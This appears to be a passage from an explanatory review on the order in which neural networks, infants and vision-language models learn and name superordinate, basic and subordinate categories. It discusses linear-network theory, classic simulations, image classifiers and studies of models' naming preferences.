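A network also makes temporary false predictions when it has learned one contrast but not the next. In an example from Saxe and colleagues, a network learning about a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose temporarily predicts that the salmon can fly. At that stage it has learned to separate animals from plants but not birds from fish, so learning that the canary flies also affects its prediction for the salmon.

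The same happens in the eight-kind taxonomy. The prediction that a dog has a given bird feature rises to about 0.11, where 1 means that the feature is present, and then falls back to zero. This error is small because the network learns the basic contrast soon after the superordinate one. The prediction that a beagle has the feature unique to Dalmatians reaches about 0.41, because the network takes much longer to learn the difference between breeds. Neither error occurs in a one-layer network that starts from zero.

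### Why the basic contrast cannot overtake the broad one

The gap between 1.6 and 1.9 is small, and it might seem that a few more dog and bird features would put the basic contrast ahead. They would not. Suppose that each superordinate category has p features of its own, each basic category has b, and each kind has k. The squared singular values are then

- superordinate: 4p + 2b + k
- basic: 2b + k
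- subordinate: k

Every feature that strengthens the basic contrast strengthens the superordinate one by the same amount. For example, no vehicle has a dog feature, so that feature helps to separate animals from vehicles as well as dogs from birds. In the original taxonomy, the features of the basic categories supply 8 of the 13 units in the superordinate contrast, and the superordinate categories' own features supply 4. If the superordinate categories had no features of their own (p = 0), the two contrasts would be equally strong, but the basic one could never be stronger.

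Category utility measures how much a person learns about a thing from a single category, so "animal" scores lower because it leaves open whether the thing has dog features or bird features. A singular value instead measures how much of the whole table one contrast can explain. At least in this network, gradient descent learns contrasts with larger singular values first, so a high category utility does not predict early learning.

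Saxe and colleagues reach the same result for a larger class of trees. In their model, each feature starts at the top of a tree with a random value, +1 or −1, and has a small chance of changing sign along every branch. If every branching point has many branches, the time to learn a level is proportional to √(M/Δ), where M is the number of categories at that level and Δ is the extra similarity that items gain by sharing a category there. If Δ stays the same, a level with four times as many categories takes twice as long to learn.

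Because people do have a basic-level advantage, they look for an exception and find one in categories with negative similarity to each other. In a regular tree, the network learns the basic contrast first only if dogs are less similar to birds than to cars. This is possible if the features are opposites, though it sounds absurd when similarity means a count of shared features. Suppose four scales on which dogs score +1, birds −1 and vehicles 0 replace the four dog features and four bird features, and we do the same for cars and boats. The similarity of dogs to birds is then 1 − 4 = −3, while their similarity to cars is still 0. The squared singular value is 17 for the basic contrast and only 5 for the superordinate one, so the network learns the basic contrast at time 1.5 and the superordinate one at time 2.4.

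The theory can predict that a network learns basic-level distinctions first, but only if the features are encoded in a particular way. Saxe and colleagues show that such a structure is possible, but they don't show that the features of real animals and vehicles have it. Counting shared features, as in the 1976 attribute lists, always favours the broad contrast in a balanced tree.

### What happens when the premises fail

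The solution assumes that the network sees all items equally often. If it sees each vehicle half as often as each animal, everything about vehicles takes twice as long to learn. The network then separates dogs from birds at time 1.9, but does not learn what vehicles have in common until about 3.3. It can already tell vehicles from animals before then, in the sense that it predicts animal features for animals and almost nothing for vehicles. In this taxonomy, the gap between the two learning times is small when all items are equally frequent, so the features common to vehicles are learned after the difference between dogs and birds as soon as vehicles are less than about 86% as frequent as animals.

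The starting weights also have to be small. If every contrast began at a strength of 0.5 instead of 0.01, the breed contrasts would be half learned before training started. Large random weights also mix the contrasts together, so they no longer grow independently. Saxe and colleagues found that two networks with large random starting weights could learn the same facts but end up with different similarities between their internal patterns.

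The solution also doesn't cover networks with earlier training, because it applies only to a network that starts with almost no knowledge. *Meta-learners' learning dynamics are unlike learners'* (2019) compares ordinary networks with ones that have already practised learning many problems of the same form, and finds that learning progresses differently in the practised networks.

Linearity is probably the least worrying premise. Rogers and McClelland's nonlinear network showed the same progression from broad to narrow. *Meta-learners' learning dynamics* also describes experiments in which deep nonlinear networks learned strong contrasts first. These experiments support the broad-to-narrow order, but the exact learning times apply only to the linear case.

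The inputs are a bigger simplification. Each kind has its own input unit, so before training, a Dalmatian's input is no more like a beagle's than a boat's. Photographs vary in how similar they are. If dogs and birds look different and breeds look alike, the inputs should reinforce the order from broad to narrow. But a red bird and a red car also look alike, and a strong resemblance of that kind could help the network learn a contrast that matches no level of the taxonomy. Saxe and colleagues do not solve the case of correlated inputs. Jain, Lake and Gureckis, in *Extending the Rogers and McClelland Model of Semantic Cognition*, treat the original model's features as a well-known limitation and extend the model to raw pixels.

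Features also do not always fit a single tree. Saxe and colleagues added one feature, perhaps "brightly coloured", to the canary and the rose in their four-item example. The contrast between animals and plants survived almost unchanged, but the two narrower contrasts no longer separated bird from fish and flower from tree. Instead, they grouped the canary with the rose and the salmon with the oak. The original narrow contrasts were equally strong, and even a small change to the table can recombine contrasts of equal strength. The broad contrast was protected because it was stronger than either.

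Finally, real features are noisy, and a weak category may never emerge. For a group of items that share a set of features more often than chance, Saxe and colleagues define a quantity called coherence:

C = SNR × (items in the category × features in the category) / √(all items × all features)

The signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) compares how often the features occur inside the category with how often they occur elsewhere. If C is 1 or less, the network does not detect the category. With 1,000 items, 1,600 features and an SNR of 1, a category of 40 items and 40 features is just large enough to detect, with C at about 1.26, but one of 30 items and 30 features is too small.

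### How "dog" can come before "animal" as a name

Children learn to say "dog" before "animal", which seems to contradict the idea that broad categories separate first. Rogers and McClelland reply that separating things is different from naming them. The network's internal patterns depend on everything it learns about an item, while a name is just one of its many outputs. How fast the network learns a name depends on how often the name appears in training and on whether similar things share it.

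To choose realistic frequencies, they counted the nouns that the mothers of two children, Adam and Sarah, used in recorded conversations. In each category, the most common basic-level name was more frequent than the superordinate name. Only three of 40 subordinate names for trees, flowers, birds and fish appeared. These counts differ from those in the printed texts that Rosch and colleagues used to argue against an explanation based on word frequency, and speech to children is clearly better evidence of what children hear.

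They then trained a larger network on 21 plants and animals, with each basic-level name occurring three times as often as each broader or narrower name. After 400 passes, the network's internal patterns separated plants from animals but did not yet separate the groups within each. After 2,000 passes, it named every tree, flower, bird and fish at the basic level. The same network showed both progressive differentiation and early basic-level naming, so the two are at least compatible.

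When every name occurred equally often, only a slight basic-level advantage in naming remained, and after about 2,000 passes the differences were negligible. Typicality still affected which names the network learned faster. It learned "penguin" faster than "bird" for penguins, but "bird" faster than "sparrow" for sparrows. Across 16 items, the correlation between typicality and a preference for the narrower name was −0.82. The penguin result fits the finding that people confirm "penguin" faster than "bird".

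Rogers and McClelland next changed the features while keeping the names equally frequent. When they kept only the features of plants and animals as a whole, the network learned superordinate names first. When they kept only the features of groups such as birds and trees, basic-level names were slightly ahead throughout. With random features, the network learned subordinate names first. Learning to output "tree" for an oak also helps the network output "tree" for a maple with a similar internal pattern, but that similarity makes it harder to learn "oak" for one and "maple" for the other.

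In Rogers and McClelland's simulations, a threefold difference in frequency produces a clear advantage for basic-level names, while similarity alone produces a small one. They conclude that similarity is the deeper cause and that frequency is more an effect than a cause, since people often use the names that come to mind easily. That may be true, but the simulations do not test it, because the network's output has no effect on which words appear in its training data.

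The two halves of the explanation are also in tension. The features that distinguish animals from plants make the network separate those two categories first, but the condition that best isolates the effect of similarity on basic-level names removes those features. When they are kept and the names are equally frequent, the basic-level advantage almost disappears. Rogers and McClelland attribute this to their fairly arbitrary choice of features, and they acknowledge that nobody knows how often children encounter the properties that all animals share.

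The result also depends on the rule for choosing a name, not just on the network's internal patterns and activations. Rogers and McClelland took the narrowest name whose activation exceeded 0.7. Under this rule the network starts with "bird" and "tree", as children do, but by 8,000 passes it answers "robin" and "oak", which most adults would not. The basic-level name was still the most active on average at the end of training, so choosing the most active name would have given a more adult-like result.

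This account explains expertise better than category utility does. Rogers and McClelland trained one network with eight times as many examples of birds as of fish, and another with the proportions reversed. After 8,000 passes, the first network named birds by species but called every fish "fish", while the second named fish by species but called every bird "bird". The extra experience had separated the internal patterns within the familiar group, which made the narrower names easier to learn. The networks needed only more practice with the same items, whereas category utility needed a special population or special weights to account for experts.

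Rogers and McClelland also tested the network by damaging it. As they added more noise to its internal patterns, it stayed most accurate on superordinate names, although basic-level names had been three times as frequent in training. If noise makes a robin's pattern resemble a salmon's, the network gets "bird" wrong but still gets "animal" right. Rogers and Patterson (2007), in *Object categorization*, later found a similar reversal of the basic-level advantage in people with semantic dementia, a disease that gradually destroys knowledge of words and things, and in healthy people who had to respond very quickly.

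This reversal is better evidence for the account than the order in which the network learned its names, because name frequency alone would not predict it. But Close and Pothos (2012), in *Object Categorization*, explain the same results with a theory based on simplicity, so the evidence is not decisive.

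## The order in which trained networks acquire categories

In theory, a network should separate animals from vehicles before it separates dogs from birds. To check this order, researchers save copies of a network, called checkpoints, during training and test how well each copy separates categories at different levels. Experiments with a very small network, an image classifier and a small language model have all found that networks learn broad categories first. But the usual scores also favour broad categories, so part of the difference between levels may come from the measurement.

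### An early model of infants' categories

Quinn and Johnson (1996), in *The Emergence of Perceptual Category Representations During Early Development*, asked whether infants first form broad categories, which they call "global", or basic-level ones. Infants who have seen many pictures of one category usually look longer at a picture from a new one. By three or four months, infants who have seen cats treat a new cat as familiar and a dog as new. Infants who have seen various mammals treat a deer as familiar and a bird or a chair as new. Infants of this age can therefore form categories at both levels, so these results don't show which level comes first.

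Quinn and Johnson's model was a network with 13 inputs, 3 hidden units and 10 outputs. They took photographs of cats, dogs, elephants, rabbits, chairs, tables, beds and dressers, and measured features such as head width, ear length and leg length in centimetres. These measurements were the inputs, with a zero for any missing feature, such as a table's ears. Eight outputs stood for the basic-level categories and two for "mammal" and "furniture". The network trained on three pictures from each category, and a category counted as learned when the correct outputs rose above 0.5 and the others stayed below it.

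The network learned to separate mammals from furniture after 120 presentations, or about five per picture. It learned elephants by 960 presentations, six more categories by 3,600 and chairs by 7,200. The patterns in the hidden units separated in the same order. After 8 presentations, the patterns for all eight categories were similar. After 480 they formed two groups, mammals and furniture, and by 7,200 each category had its own pattern.

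The 0.5 threshold favours broad categories. Half of the training pictures showed mammals, but only an eighth showed cats. A network that had learned only these frequencies would output 0.5 for "mammal" and 0.125 for "cat", so "mammal" would already be at the threshold.

Two further simulations show that this advantage cannot be the whole explanation. In one, Quinn and Johnson replaced mammals and furniture with two arbitrary groups of the same size. Cats, elephants, chairs and beds belonged to group A, and the other four categories to group B. The network learned both the groups and the basic-level categories, but neither clearly came first. Its hidden units still separated mammals from furniture by 480 presentations, although nothing in the training targets required it. In the other, the network had only the eight basic-level outputs. By 480 presentations, one hidden unit averaged between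 0.08 and 0.21 for the four mammals and between 0.79 and 0.84 for the four kinds of furniture. The basic-level categories again emerged later.

The network might also have learned the broad categories first because many of the inputs were facial measurements, which only the mammals had. But it still learned them first when the inputs were reduced to number of legs, leg length, height and width. With these four inputs, it needed up to 43,200 presentations to learn most of the basic-level categories and never learned to tell cats from dogs.

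Quinn and Johnson also report the broad-to-narrow order in networks without a hidden layer, even though Saxe and colleagues found no such order in a linear network with one layer of weights. The difference probably lies in the inputs, which are all equally dissimilar in Saxe and colleagues' theory. Quinn and Johnson's measurements make a cat more similar to a dog than to a table, and gradient descent learns fastest along the directions in which the inputs vary most. A broad-to-narrow order can come from the inputs alone, so observing it does not confirm the theory's explanation.

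### An image classifier in its first epochs

In *Do Convolutional Neural Networks Learn Class Hierarchy?* (2017), Alsallakh, Jourabloo and colleagues followed a much larger network, AlexNet, as it trained on about 1.2 million photographs from ImageNet. ImageNet takes its labels from WordNet. The 1,000 labels used in training were all at the ends of WordNet's branches, so the network never received a broader label such as "animal".

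The researchers recorded the network's mistakes in a confusion matrix, a table that shows how often the network gives each label to pictures of each class. An untrained network spreads its answers evenly over the table. After one epoch (one pass through the training pictures), the mistakes fell into large blocks, as the network mostly confused natural objects with other natural objects and artefacts with other artefacts. Smaller groups emerged in the second epoch, and by the end of training most mistakes were within narrow groups. In several publicly available trained classifiers, more than 98% of mistakes stayed within the two largest blocks.

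Alsallakh and colleagues also found that the responses of the network's early layers settled within the first two epochs, while those of deeper layers kept changing for longer. They then trained a probe, a small classifier, on the activations of each layer. Probes on early layers separated broad groups almost as well as the network's final output did, but separating narrower groups required deeper layers.

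They used this pattern to improve the network by adding temporary outputs to its layers. The first layer sorted pictures into three broad groups, and later layers sorted them into progressively more. The correct label was missing from the network's five best guesses for 13.0% of pictures, down from 19.6%. This suggests that early layers are well suited to broad distinctions, but it is little evidence of the order in which an ordinary network learns them.

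The group scores are weaker evidence for that order than the confusion matrix. An answer counts as correct for a group if it names any class in that group, so labelling a robin "eagle" is wrong for the class but correct for "bird". Every correct class answer is also a correct group answer, so overall accuracy cannot be lower for groups than for classes. If a network guessed at random among 1,000 labels, it would name the right class 0.1% of the time, but for images from a group of 400 classes it would name the right group 40% of the time. Random guessing would not produce blocks in the confusion matrix, however, so the early blocks are good evidence that the network separates broad groups before it can identify most classes.

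Results for ImageNet's labels do not show when a network acquires the basic level, because the labels include both "strawberry" and individual breeds of dog, which belong to different levels as the 1976 experiments defined them. To find where "dog" falls in the order of learning, researchers would have to compare it with both "animal" and the breeds.

### A language model that predicts the next word

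Language models usually learn by predicting the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2025), in *On the Geometry of Semantics in Next-token Prediction*, studied how categories can emerge from this task. They wrote sentences of the form "The organism that [attribute] is [subject]", with subjects such as dog, shark, apple and tulip. They then trained a transformer, the type of network used in most current language models, with only two layers.

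The analysis starts from a table with a row for each word and a column for each context, such as "The organism that lives in water is". A cell contains 1 if the word ever follows that context in the training data and 0 otherwise. Subtracting each column's average leaves a table of contrasts between words, which singular value decomposition splits into modes. In a small example, the strongest mode separates plants from animals, and the next separates mammals from other animals.

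Zhao and Thrampoulidis show that a simplified version of the model obeys the same equations as the two-layer linear network of Saxe and colleagues, and therefore also learns the strongest contrasts first. The proof requires squared error, whereas language models normally use cross-entropy, which depends on the probability the model gives to the correct word. In experiments with cross-entropy, the model also learned the strongest contrasts first, but the researchers have not proved that it must.

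The transformer's predictions followed this order too. By epoch 20, it had learned the classes "Animals" and "Plants", meaning it could recognise contexts that any of the animals, or any of the plants, could complete. It learned narrower classes, such as "lives in water" and "reproduces with pollen", between epochs 40 and 200.

A broad class may also have had more training examples. If every permitted sentence appears equally often, an attribute of all eight animals occurs in eight sentences, while an attribute of only two occurs in two. Zhao and Thrampoulidis show how strongly frequency can affect the order of learning in a classifier of handwritten digits. Two of its four classes had 100 training examples each, and the other two had 10 each. The network first assigned every picture to the same common class. By step 13 it recognised both common classes but neither rare one, and it separated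 the two rare classes last, at about step 60. The four classes had no taxonomy, so their frequencies alone could produce this order.

In the linear version, if common classes appear ten times as often as rare ones, the singular values are 3.16 for contrasts among common classes and 1 for contrasts among rare ones. Reducing the weight of each common example to a tenth makes all the singular values equal, so the network learns every contrast at the same time. Researchers could use the same adjustment to test how much of a broad category's early appearance comes from its frequency.

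Zhao and Thrampoulidis also analysed real text, using 1,000 words and 10,000 contexts from each of two collections. The groups they found were mostly grammatical. In simple children's stories, for example, two modes together picked out verbs, and a third separated past from present tense. They found groups based more on meaning in GPT-2, an older language model, but examined it only after training. Shani and colleagues followed a larger model, OLMo-7B, through training, but the human categories they used had only one level. Neither study therefore shows whether a full-sized language model separates "animal" before "dog".

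### Infants and trained networks

The order in which infants acquire categories depends on how researchers test them. Quinn and Johnson's experiment with two-month-olds, described in the review *The development of categorisation and conceptual thinking in early childhood*, agrees with their model. After seeing mammals, infants treated furniture as new, but infants who had seen cats showed no significant preference for dogs, rabbits or elephants. *From perceptual to language-mediated categorization* points out that the level infants use in such tests depends on how similar the pictures are. In another test, researchers put toys in front of a child and record the order in which the child touches them. Children grouped toys by broad category at 12 to 20 months, but did not make basic-level distinctions until 20 or even 30 months.

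Brain imaging doesn't require infants to show a preference. In *Infants have rich visual categories in ventrotemporal cortex at 2 months*, O'Doherty, Dineen and colleagues (2026) scanned awake infants with functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks changes in blood oxygen. The final data came from 101 infants at two months, 44 at nine months, and 17 adults. The infants saw 36 pictures, three from each of 12 categories, including cats, birds, trees and shopping carts. The researchers chose these from a larger set they had shown to the adults.

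For each pair of pictures, the researchers measured the similarity between the patterns of activity in a visual region. They tested whether pairs from the same category, or pairs that were both animate or both inanimate, were more similar than other pairs. At two months, both distinctions were present to a similar degree, even after the researchers controlled for size, elongation, colour and compactness. The broader distinction, animacy, therefore did not clearly come first in this region. Its correlation rose from 0.20 at two months to 0.55 at nine months and 0.66 in adults.

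The correlations at the two levels can be similar even when the categories at one level are more complete. The 36 pictures make 630 pairs, of which only 36 share a category while about half match in animacy. So in an ordinary rank correlation, a perfect category pattern could score only about 0.4, and a perfect animacy pattern almost 0.9. The study's adjustments make these limits approximate, but the limits suggest that the category pattern at two months may have been closer to complete than the animacy pattern. Some of the categories, such as food and dishware, were broader than the basic level.

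O'Doherty and colleagues compared the infants' responses with two versions of AlexNet, one untrained and one fully trained. The trained version matched the infants better at both ages, and a version trained without labels gave similar results. Long before children can speak, therefore, their brain activity has patterns that resemble the features networks use to recognise objects. The study tested no partly trained versions, so it cannot show whether a network passes through the same stages as an infant.

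In *Visual category representations in the infant brain*, Xie, Hoehl and colleagues (2022) recorded electrical activity from the scalps of 40 infants aged six to eight months as they looked at toys, bodies, houses and faces. The infants' responses matched only the middle layers of VGG-19, another image classifier, whereas adults' responses matched layers at every depth. O'Doherty and colleagues found a match with deep layers even at two months. They used fMRI, which can isolate a particular visual region, and this may explain the difference. Neither result shows when a network learns a category, because both studies compared brain responses with networks that were already trained. Xie and colleagues also did not compare broad and basic levels.

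### How the score can change the order

Broad tasks usually have fewer possible answers, so guessing is more successful. Suppose a network has to label equal numbers of dogs, birds, cars and boats. It has a 25% chance of guessing the basic-level category and a 50% chance of guessing whether the picture shows an animal or a vehicle. A simple correction is

corrected score = (accuracy − chance) / (1 − chance)

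where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The invented results below come from one set of answers, scored at both levels.

| Checkpoint | Superordinate accuracy | Basic accuracy | Superordinate, corrected | Basic, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 55% | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 80% | 70% | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 95% | 80% | 0.90 | 0.73 |

Raw accuracy is higher for the superordinate categories at every checkpoint, but the corrected score is higher for the basic categories at the first checkpoint. This can happen if most of the network's mistakes are between superordinate categories. For example, it might confuse birds with boats because both often appear against water.

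The order also depends on the threshold for counting a category as learned. With a threshold of 0.3 on the corrected score, the network learns the basic categories first. At 0.5, both levels pass at the second checkpoint, and at 0.8, only the superordinate categories ever pass. Researchers should therefore report results for several thresholds or show the full learning curves.

The number of examples is harder to equalise. If a training set contains 100 pictures of each of eight kinds, it has 400 animals, 200 dogs and 100 Dalmatians. A researcher can give every probe the same number of pictures, but the network will still have trained on more animals than dogs, because every dog is an animal. Quinn and Johnson's arbitrary groups are a good control. If real superordinate categories emerge much earlier than arbitrary groups of the same size, the number of examples cannot explain the difference.

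Training labels can also determine which categories a network learns first. Training a network only to output "dog", "bird", "car" and "boat" directly rewards separating those four categories, but not separating Dalmatians from beagles. In *Learning Hierarchical Visual Representations in Deep Neural Networks Using Hierarchical Linguistic Labels* (2018), a network trained only on subordinate labels had a very weak tendency to generalise at the basic level, and adding basic-level labels strengthened it. Broad labels do not explain the broad-first results in AlexNet or in Quinn and Johnson's network without broad outputs, because neither network received them.

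### A fairer comparison

A fair test would use the same new pictures at every level and have the network choose between two closely related categories. In the invented taxonomy, the choices would be animal or vehicle, dog or bird, and Dalmatian or beagle. Guessing would then be right half the time at every level. This is better than correcting a four-way score for guessing, because the correction does not make a four-way choice as easy as a two-way one.

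Ideally, the network would train without category labels, and the researchers would train new probes at each checkpoint, using equal numbers of pictures. They would need many checkpoints early in training, because AlexNet's broad groups were already visible after one epoch, when it had trained on more than a million pictures. Checkpoints saved only at the end of each epoch could miss the order entirely.

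Researchers should test the network before training. Even with random weights, a network preserves some of the differences between its inputs, and a probe might separate animals from vehicles by their colours or backgrounds. A score of 70% at the first checkpoint is little evidence of learning if the untrained network scores 68%. Repeating the experiment from several random starting points would show whether a small gap between category levels is reliable.

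Researchers should score a network's accuracy on each distinction both against a fixed threshold and as a share of its total improvement over the untrained network. If the network never gets more than 80% of Dalmatians and beagles right, it never learns the difference by a 90% threshold, even though it might have reached most of its final accuracy early in training.

### Where the basic level comes first

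Quinn and Johnson, Alsallakh and colleagues, and Zhao and Thrampoulidis all found that networks separate broad categories first. The clearest basic-level advantage in a network appeared in naming, in a simulation by Rogers and McClelland where basic-level names were more frequent than others.

*Basic Level Categorization Facilitates Visual Object Recognition* (2015) also describes a network that learns basic-level categories first, but only because the researchers trained it on those categories before introducing all 1,000 ImageNet classes. They based this order on how children learn. In a 1982 study they cite, children sorted almost perfectly at the basic level from age two and a half, but could not sort correctly at the subordinate level until five and a half. The experiment tests whether this order helps a network learn, so it cannot show that a network would follow the order without being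 trained that way.

Experiments with people are harder to reconcile with broad-first learning. Saxe and colleagues note that people often learn the basic level first in experiments with artificial categories, where researchers control how often each category appears. Frequency therefore cannot explain the result. Participants have to learn names and have a lifetime of experience with objects, so their internal representations may still develop from broad to narrow. But Rogers and McClelland's network showed only a slight basic-level advantage when all names were equally frequent, so the human result is still not fully explained.

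## Which level networks name, and how training labels set it

Rogers and McClelland's simulations showed that a network can learn broad distinctions first and still name things at the basic level. Vision-language models, which learn from images and text together, allow a more direct test of naming because researchers can show them a picture and record the name they give, much as Rosch and colleagues did with students in 1976. Two such models often use basic-level words, but the evidence that they prefer them as people do is weaker than it first appears. Other experiments test the effect of training labels by training image classifiers on the same pictures with broader or narrower labels.

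### Basic-level words from two models

Sawyer, Roberts and Moore (2025), in *Basic Category Usage in Vision Language Models*, tested Llama 3.2 Vision (11 billion parameters) and Molmo 7B-D on pictures from Ecoset, a collection of about 1.5 million images in 565 categories. Ecoset's makers chose frequent nouns as categories and dropped those that people rated as too abstract. Sawyer and colleagues treated all 565 categories as basic-level and drew 50 pictures at random from each, 28,250 in total. They asked each model to describe the main subject "in minimal words" and counted an answer as basic-level if it contained the name of the picture's category.

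Llama's answers contained the basic-level name for 60% of the pictures and Molmo's for 52%. The researchers argue that people use the basic level most, so a model that shares this preference should use it at least half the time. Both models met this threshold, though Molmo did so narrowly.

The 50% threshold has little justification. If a model could only choose among three levels, the basic level could be the most common choice with 34% of answers. But a model that answers freely can also use a synonym, name something else in the picture or make a mistake, so there is no natural chance level to compare the result with.

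Word matching treats all unmatched answers alike. If a model calls a rabbit a "bunny", the answer counts against the basic level, just as "animal" would. Sawyer and colleagues describe the unmatched answers as superordinate or subordinate, but the method can't distinguish either from a synonym or an error. Matching can also count a subordinate name as basic-level, as it would with "kitchen table", which contains "table". The students of 1976 gave basic-level names 99% of the time, but because of these scoring problems we can't tell how far the models fall short of that. Sorting a few hundred of the unmatched answers by hand would resolve much of this uncertainty.

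The wording of the request also affects the answers. Without "minimal words", the models often wrote several sentences. One model mentioned a "passenger plane" and then called it a "plane", and the researchers could find no clear preference in such answers. Basic-level names tend to be short and common, so asking for few words may push a model towards them. Ecoset's makers also selected its categories partly by word frequency, so a model that simply favoured common nouns would do well. Sawyer and colleagues acknowledge that this selection may affect the result.

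### A small difference between living and non-living things

The models used basic-level words slightly more for biological categories, such as antelopes and acorns, than for non-biological ones, such as anchors and balloons. The rates below come from the published counts for 204 biological and 361 non-biological categories, and differ from the paper's percentages by up to about one point.

| Pictures and prompt | Llama 3.2 Vision | Molmo 7B-D |
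|---|---|---|
| Biological, plain prompt | 63.0% | 54.0% |
| Non-biological, plain prompt | 58.8% | 51.3% |
| Biological, expert prompt | 60.0% | 48.9% |
| Non-biological, expert prompt | 51.3% | 49.4% |

Sawyer and colleagues tested these differences with a z statistic, which divides a difference by the typical size of differences that arise by chance. Values above about 2 usually count as significant. For the plain prompt, they report 38 for Llama and 30 for Molmo, but their counts give about 7.0 and 4.4. Both differences are still significant by this test, but they are only about four points for Llama and three for Molmo.

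Even the corrected values are probably too high, because the test treats all 28,250 pictures as independent. A model's successes and failures tend to cluster by category. For example, a model that always says "bunny" fails on all 50 rabbit pictures. The comparison is therefore effectively between 204 categories and 361 others. Success rates could plausibly vary between categories with a standard deviation of 30 percentage points, since some names have common synonyms and others have none. In that case, the z statistic for Llama would fall to about 1.6, which is not significant.

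The match with human behaviour is also loose. Sawyer and colleagues cite evidence that people use subordinate names more often for non-biological things. Their scoring shows that the models used the expected word less often for such things, but not that they used a subordinate name instead. The result could also arise if artefacts have more synonyms.

### Asking the model to be an expert

Birdwatchers and dog experts use subordinate names more than other people do. To look for a similar shift in the models, Sawyer and colleagues asked them to name the type of expert who would specialise in the subject of the picture, claim to be that expert, and then describe the subject in minimal words. Basic-level answers fell from 60% to 54% for Llama and from 52% to 49% for Molmo. The paper reports z statistics of 77 and 17, but recalculating them from the counts gives about 14 and 7.3. How the pictures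 are grouped into categories matters less here, because both prompts used the same pictures.

The fall is therefore real, but expertise may not explain it. Answers were limited to 30 tokens, and under the expert prompt some of those tokens went to a self-introduction. One model, shown an anchor, twice called itself a "Marinier" before mentioning the anchor. Some answers may have reached the limit before the basic-level word appeared. The fall could also come from more mistakes or more superordinate names, and counting basic-level words can't rule out either.

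Llama's rate fell more for non-biological things (7.5 points) than for biological ones (3.0), while Molmo's fell more for biological things (5.1) than for non-biological ones (1.9). The difference between the two kinds therefore doubled in Llama and nearly vanished in Molmo. The paper reports a significant z of 9 for Molmo's remaining difference, but the counts give a z of about 0.7 in the opposite direction.

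An experiment closer to Tanaka and Taylor's gives better evidence. In *Prompting invokes expert-like downward shifts in multimodal models’ conceptual hierarchies*, Leong and Lake used the system prompt, a standing instruction that comes before the user's request, to give models expertise in a particular field, then tested them inside and outside that field. GPT-4V, a version of OpenAI's GPT-4 that accepts images, used more subordinate names within its assigned field, but LLaVA, an openly available model, did not.

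In some cases, GPT-4V's naming also changed outside its assigned field. When given the role of a bird expert, it called dogs "dog" more often than it did with no role. A general tendency to give longer or more detailed answers would not explain this shift towards the broader name. The shift also suggests that the prompt changes which names the model chooses, since GPT-4V did not lose its ability to recognise breeds in this role. Leong and Lake conclude that the model normally behaves like someone of middling expertise, and that a prompt can raise or lower this level.

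GPT-4V dates from 2023, and the two models in the later study date from 2024. Neither finding seems to have been repeated on a newer model, so it is unclear whether today's models have the same preferences.

### Names below the basic level, in Italian

Naming a picture requires a model to choose one level, but researchers can also study the levels by giving a basic-level name and asking for kinds of that thing. Pedrotti, Rambelli and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans and LLMs Organize Conceptual Knowledge*, did this with 365 Italian speakers and 187 basic-level concepts from 12 broader groups, including animals, foods, clothes and vehicles. Each person listed as many kinds as they could for 15 or 16 concepts. The researchers kept the 1,696 answers that at least a tenth of the people asked about the concept had given.

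People knew far more kinds of some things than of others. "Pasta" and "dog" each had 31 common answers, while "sunflower" had one. Most Italians know hardly any subordinate names for a sunflower, so calling a pictured one "sunflower" is little evidence that they prefer basic-level names.

Pedrotti and colleagues gave the same task to six language models and two vision-language models. They ranked the answers by how readily people or models produced them, and compared the top five. The best model, Mistral's Nemo with 12 billion parameters, matched 24% of the people's answers on average. It did better on dogs, for which the people's top five were Labrador, German shepherd, dachshund, chihuahua and golden retriever. Nemo's list included three of these, plus beagle and Siberian husky, which are also reasonable answers. The 24% average is hard to judge without knowing how closely two separate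 groups of Italians would agree, since their lists would not be identical either.

On average, a third of the models' answers never appeared in a large collection of Italian web text. The largest model, Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters, named real firs but also a "white Scotch fir" and a "red California fir", neither of which exists. It also listed a candelabrum with five arms and then one with 13. The models had learned how Italian forms subordinate names, usually by adding a description to the basic-level word, but applied the pattern too freely. However, Llama also listed 26 real kinds of orchid, while people listed five, so a mismatch with people's answers is not always an error.

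A second task went in the opposite direction, from kinds to their category. The researchers put up to ten kinds that people had listed for a concept into a sentence of the form "these are types of X". They tried each possible category as X and counted the one that made the sentence most predictable to the model as the model's answer. The models found the right basic-level category out of 187 options 84–98% of the time, but the right superordinate out of 12 only 38–64% of the time.

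This is a large basic-level advantage, especially since guessing would succeed 0.5% of the time for basic-level words and 8% for superordinates. Spelling may explain much of it. Many Italian names for kinds of fir contain the word for "fir", just as "kitchen table" contains "table", so a model could often find the basic-level word by copying it from the list. Pedrotti and colleagues point this out, and add that models have probably seen subordinate names together with basic-level ones more often than with superordinates. The 12 superordinates also include both "furniture" and "furnishing", which are hard to tell apart. Repeating the test without the kinds whose names contain the basic-level word would show how much of the advantage remains.

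The researchers also tested whether models can tell typical kinds from atypical ones. A model was correct when "X is a type of dog" was more predictable for the kind people named most readily than for the one they named least readily, so guessing would score 50%. Llama 3.1 70B scored 73% for concepts with few common kinds but only 61% for those with more than ten. Most of the other models were closer to chance. The models thus connect subordinate names to the right basic-level word much better than they predict which of those names people find typical.

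### The same pictures with different labels

None of these studies shows where a preferred level comes from. A model might use "dog" because people write "dog" under pictures of dogs, or because dogs look alike and form a natural group. These explanations are easier to separate in image classifiers, because researchers can change the labels and keep the same pictures. The main experiments of this kind date from 2015 to 2023 and use networks that are small or old by current standards, so they are better evidence about how labels affect learning than about what today's models do.

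Huang, Zhen and Liu (2021), in *Semantic Relatedness Emerges in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Designed for Object Recognition*, retrained AlexNet on about 1.1 million ImageNet pictures. One version learned only to separate living things from artefacts, and another learned 19 classes such as bird, fish and container. They measured how similar each network's average responses were for every pair of the original ImageNet categories, then compared these similarities with those in a version trained on all 1,000 labels.

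The labels made little difference in the first four layers, where correlations were above 0.89, but the networks diverged after that. At the layer that served as the output in the original AlexNet, the correlation with the 1,000-label version was 0.89 for the 19-class network but only 0.65 for the two-class network, where most of the finer groups had disappeared.

The fourth layer of an ordinary AlexNet captures more than colours and edges. The similarities between categories in this layer already had a correlation of 0.51 with their similarities in WordNet, compared with 0.56 at the end of the network. If labels hardly change this layer, much of its taxonomic structure probably comes from the pictures. Some of it could still come from the labels, since even the two-class network learned the difference between living things and artefacts. Shared backgrounds are not the main reason for the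 structure. When Huang and colleagues retrained AlexNet on single objects against plain white, the similarities between categories had a correlation of 0.83 with those of the original network.

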